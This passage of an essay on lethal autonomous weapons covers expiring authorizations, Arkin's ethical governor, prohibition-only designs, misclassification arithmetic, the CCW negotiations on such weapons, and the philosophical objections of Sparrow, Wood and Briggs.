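These numbers are illustrative. No one has measured how long an army truck stays a proper target, and the average would differ between a quiet sector and a collapsing front. Assuming a constant risk is also crude, because a truck with a 40-minute drive to the battery is much more likely to stop carrying shells at minute 41 than at minute 10. If negotiators have announced a ceasefire for noon, the authorization should end by noon.

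Assuming complete certainty at the start is also generous. If the commander begins with 97% confidence, that confidence falls to 95% in two and a half minutes. If the robot has only just met a 95% standard when it identifies the truck, there is no time left.

The calculation also assumes that nobody learns anything new, which is wrong for facts the robot can see. While the robot keeps the truck in view, its evidence that the truck is on the depot road stays current. But its confidence in facts it can't observe, such as whether the battery is still fighting, decays. An authorization should therefore have at least two clocks. One would start when the robot last had a good look at the target, and the robot could reset it itself. The other would start when the commander last confirmed the reason for attacking the target, and only a person could reset it.

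The right confidence threshold depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target. If it is *k* times as bad, firing is the better choice only when confidence exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). A threshold of 95% therefore treats a wrongful attack as 19 times as bad as letting a proper target go. Someone who thought it only four times as bad would accept 80%, and the authorization could last 27 minutes. Some people will object to putting the two on one scale, and the law does not let an army excuse a violation by pointing to a large enough military gain. But anyone who sets a time limit is making a comparison of this kind, at least implicitly.

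### What it costs to lapse too early

An authorization may lapse only because the radio signal is weak, while the commander still wants a truck destroyed. If the truck then escapes and delivers shells that kill people, the safety feature will have led to their deaths.

Some of this is avoidable. Suppose one renewal message in ten goes astray. If the robot's authority lasts six minutes and the commander's computer sends one renewal every six minutes, a single lost message ends it. If the computer sends one every two minutes, three in a row have to fail, which happens to only one group of three in a thousand. (That holds for random faults. A jammer blocks all three.)

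A bigger difficulty is the workload of the people who renew the authorizations. An officer with 20 authorizations to renew every six minutes must make 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. That is about as long as the officers quoted by +972 Magazine claimed to have spent on each target that Lavender marked, and it leaves no time to find out whether the battery is still fighting. The officer will probably click "renew" on everything, or someone will write a script to do it. A script would keep renewing as long as the link worked, even if no one still thought the attack was necessary.

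It would be better to separate checking that the commander can still stop the robot from reviewing the reason for each attack. A computer can do the first by sending a signal every few minutes, and the robot would hold fire if the signal failed. The commander would do the second at longer intervals, or whenever a report arrived that might affect the reason for an attack. The robot could then act for longer after that reason had gone, but an hourly review would still be better than one required every six minutes that the commander didn't really carry out.

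### New orders based on old data

A short authorization does not help if the information behind it was wrong when the commander issued it.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. In testimony to Congress that July, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, blamed a flawed method of locating the arms agency from its street address. The databases that should have revealed the mistake didn't have the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved there about three years earlier. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

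Before the Belgrade strike, an intelligence officer doubted that the building was the agency's headquarters and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead. The case therefore involved a failure to revoke the authorization as well as outdated data.

In a more recent case, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. Iranian officials said it killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The newspaper said officers had prepared the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence, and the school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base. Because the inquiry's findings were preliminary, this explanation is less firmly established than the one for Belgrade.

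In both cases, officers had recently and explicitly approved the strike, but they relied on a record that was years out of date. A robot that required a fresh authorization would have received one and fired. Even the renewal scheme would have failed, because every renewal would have repeated the mistake.

The time limit on an authorization therefore has to run from the observation, not the signature. An authorization should list the date of the latest evidence for each fact it relies on, and the software should reject it if any of that evidence is too old for the type of target. For a building, the software might require that someone has confirmed its current use within the past week. If the reported cause is right, this would have been a better safeguard at Minab than a time limit on the order, because a school in daily use is visible from the air.

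Dates get lost easily when data passes between machines. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, describes networks in which one sensor captures data, an analytical program processes it and a weapon receives the result. These roles can shift between parts of the network as circumstances change. If the analytical program stamps its output with the time of processing, a three-year-old map reference can reach the weapon with a timestamp only seconds old.

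### The ethical adaptor

In Arkin's design, the ethical adaptor comes closest to withdrawing an authorization automatically. It switches off weapons as the robot's guilt score rises, so it responds to results rather than elapsed time.

The adaptor can only make the robot more restrictive. The score can rise during a mission but can't fall, so a run of accurate strikes does not win back a weapon that the adaptor has switched off. In Arkin's notation, if V_guilt is the score, V_max is its limit and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot, then:

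V_guilt > V_max ⇒ P_l-ethical = ∅

The symbol ∅ means the empty set, so once the score passes its limit, no lethal action is available. The robot can still fly, watch and report.

The one-way rule sensibly lets the adaptor tighten the limits but not loosen them. If it tightens them by mistake, the commander may lose some chances to fire. If it could also loosen them, a similar mistake might lead the robot to kill people the commander meant to spare. The same rule suits expiry, where the robot may end its own authorization but not extend it.

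The adaptor, though, protects against outdated orders only after a strike has done unexpected harm, and only if someone or something reports the harm. After the simulated strike that killed two civilians, it would have taken a second strike with the same result to bar lethal action completely. If the robot destroys truck A an hour after the battery has surrendered and hits nothing else, the score does not change, because the damage matched the software's prediction.

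Although Arkin's group didn't propose it, a designer could also use the guilt score to set how long each authorization lasts. As guilt rose, authorizations would expire sooner, so a robot whose predictions had turned out badly would have to check with its commander more often.

### What states have negotiated

Governments have discussed limits of this kind at the United Nations for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention already has an expiry rule for one weapon, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. States agreed on a time limit because these mines can't receive a revocation message. Under the convention's 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

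The draft on autonomous weapons is looser. The *Rolling text* (2025), which the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed in December, recommends that states restrict the types of targets a weapon can engage autonomously and the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" of its operation. It also recommends confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

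These categories match an authorization's fields quite closely, but the draft contains no numbers, so a duration of one year would still count as a limit. The limits are also among the measures that states "should" take, while the draft's outright prohibitions cover acts the laws of war already forbid, such as attacks on civilians.

Under the GGE on LAWS text, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. The first option lets people revoke the authorization, and the second can make it expire. Because of the "or", a state could rely on revocation alone, and its weapon would stay authorized if the enemy jammed the communications link. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would cover that case.

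Another clause recommends that a weapon not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Read literally, this might stop the ethical adaptor from switching off a bomb. The drafters were presumably worried about weapons that widen their own missions, and the clause would be better if it applied only to those.

The wording of these limits may have changed, because UNODA lists a later version of the text from June 2026 and a final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that day that it understood the report does not require constant direct human control or rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorized beforehand. On that reading, a commander could authorize a robot before launch and give it no further instructions, which makes the time limit on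 the authorization more important.

The experts' definition may leave out some of the weapons that most need a time limit. In the same United Nations transcript, the chair reads it as covering weapons that pick their own targets from a category, such as enemy convoys. The chair distinguished this from attacking a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation, so a weapon used that way seems to fall outside the definition. If so, the limits would apply to Arkin's aircraft but perhaps not to a robot sent after truck A. Yet an order to attack one truck can go out of date faster than an order to attack convoys, because it depends on what that truck is doing.

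States have not decided whether any of this will bind them. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so opposition from a few military powers was enough to block the mandate. Among them, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

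The conference instead told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until they finish. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, while Jurist reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Until at least the end of 2028, then, each army will mostly decide for itself how long its robots' authority to kill may last.

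## Does requiring authorization prevent more wrongful killing than prohibitions alone?

Requiring authorization prevents a wrongful killing only when the prohibitions have failed and no authorization covers the victim. How often that happens depends on why the prohibitions failed. If nobody wrote the rule that would have protected the victim, the robot may well hold fire for lack of authorization. If the software misclassified the victim as an enemy soldier, it may repeat the error when it checks for authorization.

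### Weapons that recognize only what they must not hit

The main rival to Arkin's governor is the much simpler "minimally just weapon" that Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. People choose the target and send it to the weapon, as they do now. Software in the weapon then cancels the strike if it detects something protected that the planners didn't expect, such as a red cross on a roof, a hospital at a stored location or a signal of surrender. The software doesn't interpret rules of engagement or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent incidents such as a missile strike on a Red Cross building and the bombing of a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it.

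Their case is largely about feasibility. Recognizing a few standard symbols is easier than doing everything the governor has to do, and they argued in 2018 that the technology already existed. They also think a long rulebook can cause fatal errors, especially when its rules conflict. They believe armies have a moral duty to build the simple version, but that building a system as ambitious as the governor goes beyond duty. Perception software has improved considerably since then, which weakens the argument about feasibility but not the one about conflicting rules.

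An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon reacts only to protected signs that the planners did not expect, so planners who know about the fake can still order the strike. Someone might also alter a real symbol so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz describe one experiment in which an image classifier misread doctored stop signs every time. Other researchers found no errors when the software first had to locate the sign in the scene, as a weapon would. Galliott and Scholz accept that the question needs more research.

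Gubrud (2012) suggests in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that if missiles can abort when they detect people near the target, even an imperfect ability to do so seems better than none. This is right for any given strike, because the software can only cancel it. Over a whole campaign, however, the software may do more harm than good if commanders trust it and order riskier strikes. Gubrud warns that an exaggerated belief in a weapon's precision can lead to its overuse.

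The proposal does little for people without a protected sign. Most civilians don't wear one, and farm trucks and city buses don't display one. The weapon also doesn't check whether anyone had good reason to choose its target. If a clerk enters the wrong coordinates and the missile detects nothing protected there, it will strike.

A minimally just missile still needs a target order from outside, so it can't attack whatever its prohibitions fail to rule out, and the authorization stays with the people who plan the attack. The same software would be dangerous in a robot that finds its own targets, because the robot would then be a prohibition-only design with an unusually short list of prohibitions.

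### A bus that looks like an army truck

Suppose that in one day a robotic aircraft passes over 1,000 civilian buses and 100 enemy army trucks. Its software mislabels 2% of the buses as army trucks and correctly recognizes 95% of the real ones. The aircraft attacks every vehicle it believes it may attack. (These numbers are invented.)

If the only rule prohibits attacking civilian vehicles, the aircraft attacks 20 buses and 95 trucks. If the commander also requires authorization and issues an order permitting attacks on enemy army trucks, the software checks that order using the same label it used to check the prohibition. The 20 buses pass both tests, so the added requirement doesn't prevent the attacks on them.

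Here the second check only repeats the first, so it makes the same mistakes. Two checks that each had a 2% error rate would together let through only 2% of 2%, or less than one bus in 1,000, if they made their mistakes independently, for example because they used different sensors and different software.

Conditions about place and time can fail independently of the label because they depend on the navigation system and the clock. Suppose 5% of the buses and 60% of the army trucks use the depot road. Suppose also that 10% of the buses and 50% of the trucks on that road travel before dawn.

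| Rules in force | Buses attacked per day | Army trucks attacked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on attacking civilian vehicles | 20 | 95 |
| Also requires an order: "You may attack enemy army trucks" | 20 | 95 |
| The order adds "on the depot road" | 1 | 57 |
| The order also adds "before dawn" | 0.1 | 28.5 |

With the narrowest order, the aircraft attacks one bus every ten days instead of 20 a day. This assumes the software works equally well at all hours. If darkness raised the software's error rate on buses from 2% to 10%, the aircraft would attack one every two days.

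The gain depends on the commander knowing where the enemy drives. If the depot road had carried a tenth of the buses and a tenth of the trucks, limiting attacks to that road would have cut the number of vehicles hit to 2 buses and 9.5 trucks. The share of attacks that hit buses would have stayed the same. The order would have prevented wrongful killing only by reducing the total number of attacks, as grounding the aircraft nine days out of ten would.

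Naming a particular truck in the authorization adds another barrier, because the tracking software would also have to mistake the bus for that truck. Checking the issuer's signature guards against forged orders, but it doesn't help the camera distinguish a bus from a truck.

Requiring several officers to approve an attack helps if they have separate evidence. The separate approvals that Blycha and colleagues propose would guard against a fault in one officer's system. But if every officer receives the same picture of a bus wrongly labeled "army truck", they may all approve the attack.

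A programmer could protect the buses just as well by writing the limits on place and time as prohibitions, as Arkin's group did with its kill zones. The authorization requirement matters if nobody writes any limits or orders, because the robot then holds fire. But if the commander writes an order and forgets the limits, the robot can attack trucks anywhere. The software could prevent this by rejecting any order that leaves the place or time blank.

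The authorization requirement is most useful for preventing wrongful attacks on things nobody thought to protect. Suppose the enemy army is running a mobile water plant for a besieged town, and the programmers forgot to list water supplies as protected. Two robots use the same classifier, which correctly identifies the plant as enemy equipment. One robot has only prohibitions, so it may destroy the plant, and people in the town may die for lack of clean water. The other needs an order to attack, and its order to attack army trucks doesn't cover the plant, so it leaves the plant alone.

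Nobody seems to know how common such omissions are compared with mistaken identity. If most wrongful attacks come from mislabelled vehicles, a broad authorization will prevent few of them.

Setting a minimum accuracy for the classifier may help less than it appears to. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets, with a classifier that must be at least 88% accurate overall. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 vehicles are civilian and the classifier is right about 88% of each kind. It would label 114 civilian vehicles and 44 military ones as targets. About 72% of the vehicles that met the condition for attack would then be civilian, because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones.

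### What researchers have tested

No published test seems to compare the same robot with and without an authorization requirement while keeping its prohibitions the same. The 2009 demonstrations didn't make this comparison, and recent studies measure other things.

The closest recent experiment is a DARPA-funded simulation. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a small drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. Before engaging a target, the drone needed enough confidence in its detection, several observations from different angles, and the same label in consecutive video frames. The researchers generated 215 versions of the scenario, varying details such as the number of civilians and how close they were.

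The drone classified civilians and enemies well and usually accomplished its mission, but it was bad at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in the easier scenarios. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The result shows the risk of relying on positive conditions alone. All three of the drone's conditions concerned whether it had identified the target correctly, so it could meet them even with a family standing beside the radar. Several views of an object are better evidence than one, but the same vision software processes them all. A commander can base an order on information that the drone's camera doesn't provide.

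Studies of language models don't settle the question either. The checkpoint rules in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* mix conditions for using force with prohibitions. For example, harmful actions need support from current sensor data, and the system must fall back on defensive monitoring when someone's intent is ambiguous. The researchers used the rules as one set to constrain and evaluate the model, so a good score wouldn't show which kind of rule had helped. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines whether language models follow the legal rules on targeting in simulated conflicts, and how much civilian harm they tolerate. These questions are separate from whether a model should also need an order. Arkin and colleagues propose a scoring method but report no test results for it.

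Researchers could test this directly in the simulator that Diller and colleagues built, which can replace the drone's vision with perfect or deliberately degraded information about objects. They could run the same missions under both conditions, with and without an authorization requirement. With perfect information, any wrongful attacks that the requirement prevented would be due to gaps in the prohibitions. With degraded information, researchers could count how many attacks on mislabelled buses the limits on place and time prevented. They would also need to test a version with the same limits written as prohibitions, to separate the effect of the limits from the effect of requiring an order.

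### The cost of holding fire

The narrowest order in the bus example also lets 66.5 more army trucks escape each day than the prohibition alone does. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) raises this objection to Arkin's governor, calling it a possible "choke, that prevents a wide range of legitimate lethal actions". It also says the extra checking could slow a weapon down. Missing legitimate targets is a serious problem, but the delay seems minor unless the robot has to wait for a person, because computers can compare a shot with a list of orders very quickly.

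Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many deaths the escaped trucks lead to. Suppose every attack on a bus kills 20 people. The narrow order spares 19.9 buses a day, or about 400 people, so it would save lives on balance if each extra truck that escaped led to fewer than about six deaths. (In reality, someone would presumably ground the aircraft after the first bus.) The requirement would be harder to justify with a better classifier. If the software mislabelled only one bus in 10,000, the narrow order would save about two people a day and still let the 66.5 trucks escape.

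Some people would reject this arithmetic. Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. On that view, even one bus every ten days is too many, and an army should keep the aircraft grounded if it can't reasonably expect better.

The harm from waiting for an order is clearest when someone is already under attack. Suppose a robot is escorting ambulances, and a gunman starts shooting at them. The robot identifies the gunman correctly, but its orders mention only army trucks. If it needs authorization, it would not fire, whereas a robot with only prohibitions could shoot back and might save the medics.

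A commander can prevent this with a standing authorization to defend people under attack. Gubrud, who opposes autonomous weapons in general, would allow automatic systems that protect people by shooting down incoming missiles and shells, provided they are kept off until there is a warning of attack and a human supervises them continuously. Those are good conditions for defensive authorizations too. They work best against missiles, which carry no passengers and can't surrender. A gunman in a crowd is much harder to identify, and a loose rule for defending the ambulances could get a frightened bystander killed.

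Commanders who want to avoid missed targets will be tempted to write broad orders for attack as well. In the bus example, the order to attack every enemy army truck had no effect, yet the army could truthfully have told the public that its robot fired only with authorization. An army could check for this problem by replaying recorded missions and counting the shots that the prohibitions allowed but the authorizations stopped. If the count were zero over many missions, the requirement would be having no effect. A high count wouldn't prove that the requirement was preventing wrongful killings, though, since the shots it stopped might all have been at lawful targets.

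### Can a commander judge necessity in advance?

A different objection to narrow orders is that nobody can tell hours beforehand which attacks will be necessary. According to Sparrow, judging whether an attack will bring a definite military advantage requires knowing where both sides' forces are, how the enemy will probably respond, what the wider strategic and political situation is, and whether there is a less destructive way to get the same result. Sparrow doubted that a computer could judge this without human-level general intelligence.

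Arkin's 2007 report ended with four "daunting problems", which Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reproduces. They include turning battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use in real time, and making responsibility explicit. The list doesn't name military necessity, but judging it in the field is a good example of why battlefield ethics is hard to turn into rules.

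AI systems have become far more capable since Sparrow wrote, so limited intelligence may no longer be the main obstacle. Lack of information remains a major obstacle, because even a highly capable robot may not receive word that the artillery battery has surrendered.

One reply is to let a human judge necessity for a confined area instead of for each shot. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supports using lethal robots only when militarily necessary, in narrow, well-defined military situations alongside human soldiers. He expects them to suit wars between states sooner than counterinsurgency, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

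Sparrow partly agrees. If fighting is confined to a stretch of sea or sky with few civilians, and winning there would serve an important military purpose, a commander might be able to guarantee that destroying any military object in the area would be justified. The robot then wouldn't have to judge the advantage of each attack. This is a strong argument for having a commander authorize attacks by area, at least while the battle goes as expected.

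Requiring authorization doesn't protect enemies who can no longer fight. A ship whose crew is struggling to keep it afloat may look the same on radar as one preparing to fire. The authorization covers both, so only a prohibition can protect the sinking ship, and the robot has to recognize when that prohibition applies. Arkin lists recognizing people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" that remain.

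Another suggestion is for the robot to ask a human when a case is morally difficult. Sparrow objects that recognizing a difficult case takes as much moral understanding as resolving it. An authorization requirement partly avoids this problem, because the robot can ask simply because none of its orders covers the truck, and it needs no moral understanding to find that out. But if an order does cover the truck and something else is wrong, such as prisoners in the back, the robot may have no reason to ask.

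### Which facts should the rules mention?

The prisoners are an example of what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. Briggs illustrates it in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a robot in a room full of soda-can towers. The robot's one ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to someone else.

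When the operator says "knock down the red tower", the robot refuses. The operator then tells it to drive straight ahead, and it drives through the red tower. It applied its rule correctly, but its program didn't include the fact that driving forward can knock things over. A programmer can add that fact, but must also account for towers hidden behind other towers and for one tower falling onto another. Adding every possible consequence could leave the robot computing millions of them instead of acting.

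Arkin's governor could fail in the same way. It checks only actions that the software classifies as lethal. Suppose an operator tells the robot to point a laser at a bus, and another aircraft's missile follows the laser. If no programmer has classified pointing a laser as lethal, the governor won't check whether the action is prohibited or authorized.

Authorizations help with the frame problem by reducing the number of situations in which the robot may fire. Someone writing an order for one road before dawn has far fewer surprises to anticipate than someone writing prohibitions for a whole war. Even then, the robot can still miss an important fact that no rule mentions.

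An operator can also lie to the robot. In Briggs's example, the operator says that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is green. When an improved robot trusts its own sensor instead, the operator says that the tower's owner has given it away. Briggs then imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who gives it an unethical command. If an honest user gives such a command because they forgot which tower is which, the robot stops believing them too and becomes useless.

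A signed authorization is a good defence against the lie about ownership, since the robot can check the signature instead of taking the operator's word. It's a weaker defence against the lie about color, because an officer with the right powers could sign an order that falsely describes a school bus as a troop carrier. To catch this, the robot would have to compare the description with what its own sensors detect, and someone would have to decide which to trust when the two don't match.

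### Does a robot need to kill?

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, grants supporters' claims for armed robots and argues that they count against lethal ones. If a robot aims better than any soldier and can take risks because it has no life to protect, it could move closer and shoot an enemy soldier in the knee instead of the chest. An army wins by putting enemy soldiers out of action, so killing them is unnecessary if wounding them works as well.

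The legal part of the argument rests on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, the ban on unnecessary suffering that Goodman also relies on. Schmitt and others hold that armies may attack enemy soldiers because of their status. Wood replies that this rule governs what soldiers may do, whereas a robot is a weapon and must pass the test for weapons. Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. So in Wood's view, governments that want lethal robots must first show that killing brings a military advantage that wounding doesn't.

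The moral argument is stronger than the legal one. Article 35 most plainly covers weapons that aggravate injuries regardless of who uses them, such as exploding bullets. A robot firing ordinary bullets is harder to fit under it, because the difference is only in where the software aims. In practice, a running soldier's knee is a small target, a leg wound can be fatal, and a wounded soldier may keep shooting. Wood accepts that some of the wounded would die, and that the argument fails if lethal robots turn out to be significantly more effective. The argument is still a good challenge to Arkin, who relies on robots' ability to take risks.

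Missiles are another difficulty, since a Hellfire can't be aimed to wound rather than kill. Wood suggests that small drones with light guns might do many of the same jobs at lower cost. A robot that expected it might have to kill would ask a human for permission. If nobody answered, it could still use force that it didn't expect to be lethal. Wood admits that this caution might lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly soldiers, but expects fewer deaths overall.

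Wood proposes an authorization requirement that usefully allows for lesser force. Without authority to kill, Wood's robot might still shoot out the truck's tires, whereas Arkin's would carry on with its mission. An authorization could therefore set a maximum level of force as well as a target. "You may stop truck A" and "You may kill the driver of truck A" are different orders, and the first may be enough to keep the shells from the battery. But Wood would also let humans give blanket permission in advance for whatever force the robot determines to be appropriate. If a commander did that routinely, the requirement would restrain the robot no more than an order to attack every truck would.

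### Would perfect compliance be enough?

Sparrow has a further objection that would apply even if the aircraft never attacked a bus. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that we must treat even our enemies in war as people. A soldier who decides to shoot an enemy at least acknowledges that the decision is about a person. If a robot decides, it may seem that nobody has made a decision about that person's life.

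If authorization is required, one can reply that the commander decided and the robot was only the means. Sparrow takes this reply seriously. An officer who launches a cruise missile usually doesn't know who will die, and someone who lays a mine can't know. If those people can still stand in the right relationship to their victims, perhaps a commander who launches a robot can too. This is more plausible when the order is narrow. An officer who authorizes an attack on truck A has to think about the people in it, while one who authorizes attacks on every truck in a district may think about nobody in particular.

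But a means of killing can be disrespectful. Armies may kill enemy soldiers, yet they may not mutilate the bodies, even though the dead do not suffer. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared customs. Sparrow argues that widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that people regard this way of killing as disrespectful too. Even a carefully written order from a commander would not change that. Sparrow thinks the revulsion is enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

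Sparrow concedes that an argument from convention is weaker than many critics of these weapons would like. Customs change, and people who grow up with armed robots may find them no more disrespectful than artillery. In the survey for Arkin's Army project, only a small majority objected to robots taking human life, too few to show a settled custom. Still, if Sparrow is right, killing the driver of truck A would be wrong even if it was militarily necessary, the commander had authorized it and it violated no prohibition.
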